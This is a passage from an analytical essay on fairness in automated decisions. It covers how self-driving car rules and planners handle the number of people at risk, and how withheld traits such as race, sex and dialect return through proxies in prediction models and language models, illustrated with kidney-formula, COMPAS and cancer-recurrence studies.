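This distinction is weaker than it looks, because Parliament also passed the Aviation Security Act before anyone knew who would be on a hijacked plane. Any citizen might have turned out to be a passenger or a person on the ground. In both cases, actual people are at risk at the moment of decision. A better distinction may be the likelihood of death. Shooting down an airliner is certain or nearly certain to kill everyone on board, whereas a car's possible paths usually carry different risks of injury. If so, the argument for letting a car count is strongest when the risk to the smaller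 group is low, and weakest in the example where either five people or one will certainly die.

### What the German law requires

Parliament turned some of these rules into law in 2021. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act requires a car with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not weight those lives by personal characteristics. The section does not mention the number of people, so it neither repeats the commission's ban on offsetting nor requires manufacturers to save as many people as possible.

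A manufacturer could argue that counting follows from the duty to reduce harm, since one death is less harm than five. An opponent could answer that the constitution's guarantee of dignity limits that duty, as in the aircraft case. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, conclude that the Act does not handle unavoidable accidents well. Lütge had helped to write the rules that preceded the Act.

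A 2022 decree added that a car that can protect its occupants only by endangering people outside must not treat the protection of those outside as less important. Having paid for the ride therefore does not entitle a lone passenger to priority over a pedestrian. The decree does not settle whether a car with four passengers may favor them over one pedestrian because there are more of them. Rule 9's ban on sacrificing uninvolved people suggests that it may not, at least if the passengers created the risk.

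### The European and UN rules

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the technical requirements that a fully automated vehicle must meet for approval in the EU. Its rules for emergencies closely resemble the German ones. The system must minimize risks to occupants and other road users. It may not weight lives by personal characteristics or rank people outside the vehicle below those inside. The performance requirements contain no rule about the number of people at risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation in March 2026 to add requirements for automated valet parking, but left these provisions unchanged.

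Neither the German nor the European ban requires blinding. The EU regulation lists wheelchair users among the road users that a vehicle may need to detect and respond to, and it requires manufacturers to take road users' vulnerability into account. A car could hardly do this without detecting the wheelchair. It may use this information to predict how fast the person can get out of the way, and so to leave more room, but not to treat that person's life as worth less. The bans restrict the software's objective, so a regulator checking compliance has to examine how the software uses what it detects.

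Numbers do enter European law earlier, when a car is being approved. The regulation defines an unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. The German commission likewise wanted the state to license automated cars only if they promised less harm than human drivers. Such comparisons normally add up injuries across many people and journeys, so a regulator can count people even if the car never does so on the road.

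In June 2026 a forum hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted rules that *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. They must also run an audited safety management system, record safety data and monitor their vehicles after sale. Neither the article nor the summary in UNECE's *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) mentions personal characteristics or the number of people at risk.

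Comparing the machine with a human driver does not settle the question either. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* proposes to let manufacturers explain how they apply the standard of a "competent and careful" driver, and does not presume that any one approach is best. A careful driver in a skid has a fraction of a second to react and probably does not count the people at risk, so imitating that driver gives a machine little guidance on choosing between endangering five people and endangering one.

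The drafters also had to consider whom to count. According to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), an expert from Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". The draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as pedestrian and cyclist behaviour. Some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the matter to a meeting in July.

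### What the public prefers

The largest study of public opinion on these choices is *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018) by Edmond Awad and colleagues. Its website showed visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asked them to choose which of two groups should die. The groups varied in size, age, sex, fitness and social status, among other things, and could include pets. More than two million people made about 40 million choices. The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old.

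German law matches the first preference, leaves open the second, about numbers, and prohibits acting on the third, about age. A legislator who wanted to follow the public on numbers but not on age would need a reason other than public preference, because the same respondents expressed both preferences.

The experiment is also limited evidence about counting. The visitors chose to take part and were not a representative sample. They saw each person's traits as labelled facts and knew for certain who would die. Choosing to spare the larger group in that setting doesn't show how much extra risk someone thinks a lone cyclist should bear so that a car can keep further away from a bus queue.

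Brändle and Schmidt (2021), in *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, argue that in a society whose members hold different moral views, such a rule is legitimate only if its justification starts from moral commitments that all reasonable citizens share. They argue that majority acceptance is not enough, nor is deriving the rule from a single moral theory. By this standard, the ban on weighting by personal characteristics seems easier to justify than any rule on numbers, since the German commission agreed on the ban but could not fully agree about offsetting.

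### Planners that count without a headcount

Suppose a legislator did decide that cars should not count people. Deleting a field called "number of people" would achieve almost nothing, because a car's software may have no such field. Its perception system produces a list of detected objects, and its planner compares possible paths. A simple planner gives each path a cost:

cost(path) = Σ_i p_i(path) × h_i(path)

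Here p_i is the probability that the car will hit person i if it takes the path, h_i is how badly it would hurt that person, and the sum covers everyone detected. Suppose the car is certain to hit and kill everyone on whichever path it takes, and a death counts as a harm of 1. The sum is then 5 for the path with five people and 1 for the path with one person, so the planner takes the second. The sum has one term for each person, so it reflects the number of people even though the planner was never given a headcount.

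The same sum can affect ordinary driving. When a car passes between five people at a bus stop and a single cyclist, a planner that adds up risks will leave more room for the group, all else being equal. Kriebitz and colleagues note that choosing how far to stay from a cyclist or a truck already distributes risk. These small shifts happen far more often than crashes with failed brakes, and bystanders would not recognize them as decisions about numbers.

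A designer could hide the headcount more thoroughly by giving the planner only a map of occupied space, but five people usually take up more space than one, so the occupied area is still a proxy for the number. Reducing each path to a single yes-or-no entry, "someone is here", would remove the proxy, but it would also remove information that the car needs to avoid hitting anyone. To brake for the second of two children crossing the road, the planner needs data showing that there is a second child and where she is going, and a system that can keep track of individuals can also count them.

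Adding up harms also allows enough minor injuries to outweigh a death. Lütge told Just Auto that a car should graze several people rather than kill one. A planner that adds up harms will usually do the same, but if a death counts as 1 and a graze as 0.02, it will kill one person to spare 51 others a graze. Scanlon rejects this kind of trade in the case of Jones and the football match. Designers can avoid it without hiding any information from the planner, for example by having it compare expected deaths first and consider minor injuries only to break ties.

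### Rules that look at the worst-off person

If a system counts people by summing over them, its designers can replace the sum with another rule. Derek Leben proposed one in *A Rawlsian Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). The car estimates each person's chance of survival under each available action, then picks the action whose lowest chance is highest. Leben argues that people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, who did not know which of those involved they would be, would want to protect whoever was worst off.

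The next table compares this rule with a planner that minimizes expected deaths. In each case, the car must take either a path with five people or a path with one, and the people on the other path are safe.

| Risk of death on each path | Minimize expected deaths | Minimize the worst individual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Five people at 0.90 each, one at 0.90 | Takes the path with one (0.90 deaths, not 4.50) | Tie |
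| Five people at 0.10 each, one at 0.45 | Takes the path with one (0.45 deaths, not 0.50) | Takes the path with five |
| Five people at 0.80 each, one at 0.85 | Takes the path with one (0.85 deaths, not 4.00) | Takes the path with five |

The second row is the best case for Leben's rule. The rule spreads a small risk over five people instead of putting a large one on a single person, and this adds only 0.05 expected deaths. The third row is the worst case, because the rule adds more than three expected deaths to raise the lowest chance of survival from 0.15 to 0.20. Someone behind the veil who was equally likely to be any of the six, and who simply wanted to survive, would reject the rule here. Rawls's thought experiment therefore supports Leben's rule only if the people in it are unusually cautious.

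The rule doesn't reliably ignore numbers either. A common way to break the tie in the first row is to compare the second-lowest chances of survival, then the third-lowest, and so on. The second-lowest chance is 0.10 if the car takes the path with five people, and 1 if it takes the other path, because only one person is then in danger. This tie-breaker therefore saves the five, much as Scanlon's does.

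Measurement errors can also make the car's choice depend on group size, even if it doesn't count people. Suppose that all six people face the same true risk, and that the car's estimates have random errors that are independent and equally large for everyone. Each person is then equally likely to have the highest estimate, so the probability that it belongs to one of the five is 5/6. The car therefore steers away from the five with probability 5/6, which is also their chance in the weighted lottery. If the error is the same for all five, for instance because they are standing in the same poor light, their chance moves back towards 1/2.

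Designers can also mix these objectives. In *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (2021), Maximilian Geisslinger, Lütge and colleagues proposed that a planner should combine total risk, how equally the risk is distributed and the worst individual risk. Someone then has to choose how much weight each gets, and the weights determine how many people at lower risk outweigh one person at higher risk.

### What cars can perceive

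In 2017 the Ethics Commission pointed out that no car had all the information needed to forecast a crash's effects reliably. Cars have since become much better at detecting people. Current self-driving systems use cameras, often with radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), to detect pedestrians and cyclists individually and predict their movements, so they can count the people they detect. Predicting who would survive a collision is much harder, because survival depends on the angle of impact, how each person falls and how healthy they are.

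Some perception systems can also learn to recognize traits that the law forbids them to weigh. The public dataset nuScenes, which researchers use to train and test such systems, has separate labels for adults, children, people in wheelchairs, police officers and construction workers. These distinctions are useful because a child may run into the road and a police officer may be directing traffic. The labels do not cover whether someone is a doctor or homeless, which the pictures in the Moral Machine showed.

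Even a count can be wrong. People in a group hide one another from a car's sensors, and the car often cannot detect how many passengers are in the van ahead. The European Commission's valet-parking rules reflect part of this problem, since they require manufacturers to specify the smallest vulnerable road user their system can detect. Xinyue Li and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors in *Bias Behind the Wheel* and found that the detectors missed children considerably more often than adults. A planner that relied on such a detector would leave children out more often than adults, even if it gave every detected person the same weight.

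## Demographic traits: how a withheld fact comes back through other data

Deleting race from the records that dispatch software receives still leaves possible proxies for it, such as the patient's postcode, insurer and first language, and the caller's own words. Race can still affect the software's score through these proxies in two ways. The software may be able to infer a patient's race from several proxies together. Training may also give a proxy extra weight because it varies with race, even if the software never infers anyone's race.

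### How weak proxies add up

Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and each of a set of yes-or-no facts is true of 60% of group A and 40% of group B. Guessing that a person is in A if one of these facts is true of them, and in B if it is false, is right only 60% of the time.

Now suppose that the facts are independent within each group, so that knowing one of them doesn't help to predict another once the group is known. The best guess is then A if most of the facts are true and B if most are false, with a coin toss for ties. For a member of group A, the number of true facts K out of n follows a binomial distribution with probability 0.6, so the guess is right with probability:

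P(correct) = P(K > n/2) + ½ P(K = n/2)

The result for group B is the same by symmetry. Ten facts identify the group about 73% of the time, fifty about 92% and a hundred about 98%. Accuracy rises because the expected majority grows in proportion to n, while the random scatter around it grows only with the square root of n.

Real proxies overlap, so each additional one adds less information. Someone's postcode, income and insurer, for example, all partly reflect how rich they are. If every pair of facts has a correlation of ρ within each group, n facts carry roughly as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, a hundred facts carry about as much information as nine independent ones, and a system using them would identify the group about 73% of the time, compared with 98% if all hundred were independent. The number of inputs alone is therefore a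 poor guide to how well a system could reconstruct a trait. Many of the Swedish dispatch model's inputs, for example, are words from the same short notes.

### How a proxy takes on the trait's weight

The second route needs no reconstruction. Let y be the outcome that a model predicts, x an input and a the withheld trait, which is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. Suppose that both x and a affect the outcome (constants omitted):

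y = βx + γa + noise

Suppose also that the trait moves with x at rate δ, and write u for the part of the trait that is uncorrelated with x:

a = δx + u

Substituting the second line into the first gives:

y = (β + γδ)x + (γu + noise)

Nothing in the last bracket is correlated with x. So with enough data, a linear regression fitted without the trait will give x a weight of β + γδ instead of β. Statisticians call the difference, γδ, omitted-variable bias.

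A model without access to a trait gives extra weight to a proxy for it, equal to the trait's effect on the outcome multiplied by how strongly the proxy signals the trait. Suppose each regular medicine a patient takes adds 2 points to her risk, being over 75 adds 10 points, and each extra medicine raises the probability that she is over 75 by 0.1. A model without access to age will add 2 + 10 × 0.1 = 3 points for each medicine. It will overestimate the risk for a 40-year-old who takes eight medicines, because most people who take that many are old, and underestimate it for a healthy 80-year-old who takes none.

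The same algebra shows how much of the trait's effect returns when the trait is withheld. Let D be the difference between the two groups' averages of x. If the model is given the trait, its average scores for the two groups differ by βD + γ. If it isn't, they differ by (β + γδ)D, which equals βD + γr², where r is the correlation between x and the trait. With several proxies, r² becomes the share of the variation in the trait that they jointly account for. For n of the independent 60/40 facts above, that share is n/(n + 24).

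| Number of independent proxies | How often they identify the group | Share of the trait's own effect that returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 4% |
| 10 | 73% | 29% |
| 50 | 92% | 68% |
| 100 | 98% | 81% |

In this model, blinding always removes some of the trait's own effect on the average gap, but less than a fifth of it when there are a hundred good proxies. If γ has the opposite sign to βD, the trait was offsetting part of a gap that x produces, so withholding it widens the gap.

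Developers who are allowed to use the trait in training can avoid the shift. They fit the model with both x and a, then give everyone the same value of a when the model is in use, so that x keeps its weight of β. This requires them to collect data on the trait they want to withhold from the finished model.

### A hidden group in a triage task

These formulas describe models fitted to data. But language models often judge people from a prompt with at most a few examples. In *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, Wu and Xiao (2026) tested how four language models treat proxies in that setting.

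Each prompt described two simulated patients, and the model had to choose which one to prioritize. Each description had six, twelve or eighteen numeric fields with clinical names. Two-thirds of the fields always helped to predict a patient's true risk. The rest were proxies, whose values tended to be higher in one of two hidden groups. The prompt never mentioned the groups, and group membership had no direct effect on risk. The experimenters could set how much of the variation in risk came from the proxies themselves, from none to about a third.

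They then ran a counterfactual swap, replacing one patient's proxy values with those she would have had in the other group and keeping everything else the same. They recorded how far the probability of choosing her changed, and they call this change, in percentage points, the model's reliance on the proxies. Each condition used 99 pairs of patients, shown in both orders so that a tendency to pick the first patient could not distort the result.

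Whether a reliance of 20 points is right depends on what the proxies predict. Wu and Xiao therefore compared each language model with a reference learner, which shows how much reliance the examples in the model's prompt support. The learner is a Bayesian linear regression fitted to those same examples, eighty patients with risk scores.

When the proxies predicted nothing, the learner's average reliance on them with twelve fields was zero, compared with about 21 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 25 for Qwen3.7-max and 29 for GPT-5.6 Terra. In a version without examples, the prompt stated that higher values meant greater severity, which could justify some reliance on the proxies. The version with eighty examples did not include this statement.

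The experimenters next made the proxies more predictive, until the learner's reliance reached 23 points. If the language models had adjusted as much as the learner, their reliance plotted against the learner's would have had a slope of 1. The slope was 0.05 for Sonnet, DeepSeek and Qwen pooled, and 0.28 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.53) in a repeated measurement of GPT-5.6 Terra. DeepSeek's reliance was 24 points when the learner's was zero and 21 points when the learner's was 23. Almost all of the 24 points is unwarranted and the 21 points is about right, but an auditor who ran only the counterfactual swap would see nearly the same result in both cases.

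Part of the reason is how the prompt displays the proxies. Wu and Xiao divided each proxy into four bands and labelled the bands either "level 1" to "level 4" or with arbitrary two-letter codes. Both versions contained the same information, and the proxies again predicted nothing.

| Model | Reliance with ordered labels | Reliance with arbitrary codes | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
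| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | −1.5 | 10.1 (3.0 to 17.7) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3 | 2.0 | 5.3 (0.5 to 10.1) |
| Qwen3.7-max | 26.8 | 10.1 | 16.7 (5.6 to 27.8) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.1 | 4.6 | 5.6 (−1.5 to 12.6) |

The models apparently treat a higher level as a sign of greater need. If levels run higher in one group, that group gets priority, even though the model has not been told that the group exists. Field names also mattered. When the experimenters labelled the same numbers as neighbourhood and occupation data instead of biomarkers, reliance without examples fell by 7 to 21 points. For Sonnet and GPT-5.6 Terra, most of this difference disappeared with eighty examples in the prompt.

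A test on real hospital records gave a different result. Sonnet had to decide which of two discharged diabetes patients to call first. The proxies for race were the patient's insurer and source of admission. These have no natural order, and neither was part of the rule that defined risk. The prompt left out race, which the experimenters used only to work out which insurer and admission source a patient might have had in the other racial group. Substituting those values changed Sonnet's choices by 0.2 points on average over 1,200 pairs, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.9.

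This is only partly reassuring. In most of the pairs the swap changed neither category, although the effect was still only 0.5 points in the 379 pairs where it changed at least one. Sonnet could also use the insurer field when the contrast was stark. In a separate check, the experimenters made Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, predictive of risk. Changing the insurer from private insurance to Medicaid then moved Sonnet's choices by 40.3 points, when the true rule supported 10.4. The real-record test also covers only one model and one dataset.

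In the simulated task, the models were blind to the group and still treated its members differently. Neither of the two routes explains this. The models had no reason to reconstruct a group that the prompt never mentioned, and the shifted-weight formula gives no extra weight to proxies when group membership has no effect on the outcome. Withholding the group label therefore cannot fix the problem, but Wu and Xiao never showed the models the label, so their experiment does not show whether an unblinded model would have done worse. Changing the display may reduce the problem. Another remedy is to state the scoring rule. When the prompt gave Sonnet the weight of every field in a side test, its reliance on the proxies fell to exactly zero.

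### Names left in the file

Rozado (2026) did compare the two in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. He asked 20 language models to choose between a man and a woman in twelve situations where being chosen benefits the person, such as a promotion, a mortgage or an organ transplant. Each candidate came with a document, such as an application letter or a medical report. Every pair of documents appeared twice, with the genders switched the second time, so the quality of the documents could not favour either gender.

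The models chose the woman 56.4% of the time when given both a gender field and a gendered first name, and 54.1% of the time when the field was removed but the names remained. Removing the field therefore cut the deviation from an even split by about a third. In the two medical situations, triage and the organ transplant, the preference for women was not statistically significant even with the field present.

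The results for ethnicity were different. When the data included an ethnicity field, the models chose white candidates very slightly less often than others. Without the field, they chose all groups at roughly equal rates, even though the names still came from lists typical of each ethnic group. A proxy can therefore stay in the data without having a measurable effect. But the original difference was tiny, so this shows only that there was little bias for the names to reproduce in these tasks.

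### Race in medical images

Even after a hospital deletes race from a patient's file, a model may be able to infer it from the patient's X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images alone. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random member of a group higher than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models reached 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, although radiologists generally believed the task was almost impossible.

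The team looked for an ordinary explanation but found none. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached about 0.65. Race remained detectable at better than chance even in images of four by four pixels. A designer who wanted to remove the signal would not know which part of the image to change.

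Race is harder to predict from some kinds of medical images. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, but race less well. Their race predictions also carried over poorly to other hospitals and seemed to depend on known differences between the patient populations. However, *Bias in vital signs* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, and vital signs would be useful to any triage system.

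A model that can read race from an image doesn't necessarily use it in a diagnosis. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) discusses earlier work on models trained to diagnose a single disease from chest X-rays. These models carried about as much racial information as a model trained on everyday photographs, which suggests that learning to diagnose added little or no reliance on race. But Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, found a case where demographic traces did affect diagnosis. When they erased the traces of sex, race and age that a simple linear model could read from the internal data of chest X-ray models, the age groups differed less in how often the diagnostic model called sick patients healthy.

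### Dialect and the unstated trait

People also reveal group membership by how they write. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave language models texts in African American English and in standard American English, some matched in meaning, and asked for judgements about the writer. The prompts never mentioned race. In hypothetical trials where a short text by the defendant was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants who had committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English.

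When the prompts named African Americans openly, the same models described them much more favourably. Training with human feedback, which companies use to make models helpful and inoffensive, improved what GPT-3.5 said about African Americans as a group but left its associations with the dialect about as negative as before.

Those models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, are now old, but later ones show the same split. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. All 19 were less likely to call a person hireable when a self-introduction was in the dialect, by an average of 30.5 percentage points. When the cue was a name typical of Black Americans, all 19 were slightly more likely to call the person hireable, by an average of 3.1 points. The dialect test used only 15 pairs of introductions, so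 the exact size of that gap is uncertain. Törnberg suggests that companies have corrected the bias that auditors can most easily test for.

Other dialects and cues have similar effects. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) found that ten open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) linked both African American English and Nigerian Pidgin to more negative words about tenants, neighbours and roommates. The models treated standard Nigerian English better than standard American English when judging tenants but worse when judging roommates, so the speaker's nationality cannot fully explain the results. *LLMs Infer Protected Attributes Beyond Proxy Features* (Staufer) reports early results in which tone, spelling mistakes and local references in a user's message changed which jobs a model recommended.

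Dialect is harder to withhold than a gender field because it runs throughout the text the system has to read. Removing it requires rewriting the person's words.

### A race-blind algorithm with the wrong target

In all these cases, the withheld trait or its proxies enter through the system's inputs, but the best-known failure of a race-blind algorithm came from what it was trained to predict. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), examined software that American hospitals used to select patients for extra-care programmes. It did not receive race as an input. Hospitals used its risk scores as a measure of medical need, but its makers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care.

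Cost doesn't accurately reflect need when some people get less care for the same illness. In the hospital data the team studied, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A system that accurately predicts cost will therefore give a Black patient a lower score than an equally sick white patient. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than white patients.

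The software had little wrong with it as a predictor of cost, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same amount. Adding the patients' race would hardly have changed its predictions, because the other data already contained nearly everything that race could reveal about cost. Removing every proxy for race would not have solved the problem either. The software would still have ranked patients by expected spending, and patients whose illnesses had gone untreated would still have been expected to cost little.

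The team's solution was to change the prediction target. They trained one new model to predict cost and another to predict the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the first model and 26.7% under the second. Neither model received race as an input, so the difference came from their prediction targets.

### Is unawareness possible for a language model?

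Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that fairness through unawareness is impossible for general-purpose language models, for several reasons. The models learn from enormous amounts of text full of references to gender, religion and nationality. They can also guess an author's age, sex and location from ordinary writing. Removing such traits from a text often damages it. In one of the paper's examples, Alice finds a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. Deleting "Portugal" removes both the reason the trip was easy and the hint that she went to Brazil. Finally, outsiders cannot check what a model has learned, because developers publish too little about their training data.

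Much of this concerns training, but a decision-maker can know about a subject and still lack a fact about a particular person. A model trained on a great deal of text about Portugal still cannot determine where a given loan applicant was born if nothing in the application reveals it.

The point about guessing is much harder to answer. An application letter, a social media post or a transcript of an emergency call may reveal a trait in hundreds of small ways, and the first table shows how quickly weak signals add up when they are independent. Anthis and colleagues are probably right that complete blinding is unachievable for free text of any length. Blinding is more realistic when the system receives a few structured fields that designers can check one at a time, but a general-purpose model is useful largely because it isn't limited to such fields.

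Defenders of unawareness can accept all this and still recommend it, because a system that can partly infer a withheld trait can still be less biased than one that is told it. Höltgen and Oliver provide the best evidence for this, from conventional prediction models. On American and Swiss data about income and employment, leaving out sex, race or citizenship reduced the gap between groups' rates of favourable predictions by 15% to 80%, even though many proxies remained in the data, and accuracy fell by less than 1%.

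Their explanation is that logistic regression, a common type of model, can turn a modest average difference into a large one. The model adds a fixed bonus or penalty for group membership, then converts the total into a probability. The bonus or penalty changes the probability most near 50%, which is often the cutoff for a decision. For example, a penalty that lowers a probability from 95% to 90% would lower another from 68% to 50%. In an example using census data from New York, a model given only education and sex predicted an income of at least $50,000 for men with an associate's degree, but for women only if they had a master's. When the model wasn't given sex, the education requirement was the same for both.

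They also approximated the Austrian job-training algorithm with Swiss data. The original subtracted points for being a woman and subtracted more for care obligations, which it counted only for women. If gender were deleted from such a model but care obligations were kept, anyone recorded as having them would still be identifiable as a woman. In the Swiss approximation, one type of model put 8.3% of women and 3.9% of men in the high-risk group, which the Austrian scheme would have denied training. Without gender, the figures were 6.1% and 4.5%. The gap shrank from 4.4 percentage points to 1.6, though some of the difference came back through other data.

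The evidence for language models is mixed. Rozado's gender result supports withholding, since removing the gender field helped even with the names left in. The work on dialect by Hofmann and Törnberg is evidence against it. If training has taught a model to be careful when race is explicit, deleting the word "Black" but leaving the dialect might remove the cue to be careful while the dialect still triggers the stereotype.

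Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, came closest to testing this. They asked three models to rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness, with and without a label naming the dialect. The label made two of the three models less biased against African American English when they rated each tweet alone, but it made two of the three more biased when they rated a pair of tweets side by side. One model, DeepSeek-V3, showed both effects. A designer who deletes the label from a hiring tool would therefore need to test the tool in the format it will use, since a result from scoring applicants one by one may not hold when the tool ranks them against each other.

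## What is lost when a useful fact is withheld

Some withheld facts would have helped the system to decide well. Without them it makes mistakes that it could have avoided, and the cost can take three forms:

- The system becomes less accurate on average.
- The extra errors fall mainly on one group.
- The system misreads other facts about a disadvantaged person, because it lacks the context that explains them.

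These losses often occur together, but designers who measure only average accuracy can easily miss the last two.

### A kidney formula without race

Doctors judge how well a patient's kidneys work by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), which is roughly how much blood the kidneys filter per minute. Measuring it directly is slow, so laboratories usually estimate it from age, sex and the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. A formula published in 2009 also multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black. Its developers had found that Black participants in their studies had a higher measured GFR, on average, than other participants with the same creatinine level.

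The multiplier affected who could get a new kidney. American patients who are not yet on dialysis start building up waiting time for a transplant only when their GFR falls to 20 or below. If the formula gave 18 before the race adjustment, a white patient's waiting time could begin, but a Black patient's estimate was raised to 20.9, so hers could not begin until her kidneys got worse.

In 2021 a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a new formula that leaves out race. In *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (2021), Lesley Inker and colleagues tested it against direct measurements in 4,050 people. The table gives the median error in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size.

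| Formula | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 formula with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009 formula with the race multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 formula, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Deleting the multiplier reduced accuracy only for Black patients, while refitting the formula spread the loss across everyone. The refitted formula was still less accurate overall than the old one. Its median error was about the same size for Black participants but larger for the others, who made up about 86% of the people tested. The loss was moderate, since at least 85% of the estimates were within 30% of the measured value under every formula.

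Black patients waiting for a transplant still benefited, because the new formula tended to underestimate their kidney function, and a low estimate puts a patient on the list sooner. In 2023 the American transplant network began requiring hospitals to restore the waiting time that Black patients had lost under the old formula. By March 2024 more than 14,300 of them had received credit, averaging two years, according to the United Network for Organ Sharing, which managed the waiting list.

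The same low estimate can do harm elsewhere, for example if a doctor uses it to reduce a drug dose or turn away someone who wants to donate a kidney. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which removing race made the differences between Black and white patients in kidney failure and death look smaller than they were, which could draw attention away from a real disparity.

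### Errors that fall on one group

A small change in average accuracy can hide a large change for some people. Take a set of people whose other data are identical. A share p of them belong to some group, and membership raises a person's risk by γ. A model blinded to membership has to give them all the same prediction, and the most accurate one is their average risk. This is too low by (1 − p)γ for each member and too high by pγ for everyone else. Compared with a model that knows who is a member, the mean squared error rises by:

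p(1 − p)γ²

Suppose a tenth of these people are members and membership adds 10 percentage points of risk. The prediction is then 9 points too low for members and 1 point too high for the rest. But the mean squared error rises by only 0.0009, which a designer could mistake for no loss.

Courts in the United States use COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending without using their sex. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) compared these scores with whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, reoffended. Among those who scored 7, more than 60% of the men reoffended but fewer than 50% of the women. Across the range, women reoffended about as often as men who scored about two points lower. A judge who detained everyone with a score of 7 or more would therefore jail some women who were less likely to reoffend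 than some of the men she released.

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that courts could detain fewer people with no loss of public safety if they considered defendants' sex. They describe reliance on the sex-neutral score as discrimination against women, using an economic definition that covers ignorance as well as prejudice. Wisconsin has separate tools for men and women. Its Supreme Court approved this in 2016, reasoning that it makes the estimates more accurate, but did not rule on whether it violates the constitutional right to equal protection.

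Every statistical score judges people by what others like them have done. When the score takes sex into account, a man gets a higher one than a woman with the same record because of what other men have done, while a sex-neutral score judges women partly by the behaviour of men. A man could still object that a criminal record is an acceptable ground for jailing someone and sex is not. Reoffending data cannot refute that moral position, but holding to it means detaining some women for a risk they do not pose.

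The cancer research by Khor and colleagues shows more fully who gains and who loses. They studied 4,230 patients in southern California who had had surgery for colorectal cancer, and predicted whose cancer would return within three years. Doctors can use such predictions to decide who needs close follow-up. The next table compares a model that leaves out race and ethnicity with one that includes them. In both, a predicted risk above 5% counts as high.

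| Patients | Recurrences missed, without race | Recurrences missed, with race | False alarms, without race | False alarms, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% |
| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% |
| All | 7.2% | 7.3% | 68.2% | 69.9% |

The models with and without race both had an AUC of 0.75, and they missed almost the same share of recurrences overall. Withholding race mostly changed whose recurrences the model missed. Cancer returned in 9.5% of white patients and in 12.5% to 13.8% of the other groups, so the model without race tended to overestimate the risk for white patients and underestimate it for the others.

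The results do not all favour including race, which led to many more false alarms among Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients. Khor and colleagues calculated a net benefit, which weighs the recurrences a model catches against the unnecessary follow-up it causes. By that measure, the model without race was better for white and Black patients, and the model with race was better for the other two groups. The groups were also small, and the 12.0% for Hispanic patients has a 95% interval from 6.0% to 18.6%.

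When the team fitted a separate model for each group, the AUC fell to 0.73, probably because each model had too few patients to learn from. This does not contradict Good's theorem, because the models had to estimate their probabilities from limited data.

### When a missing fact changes what the others mean

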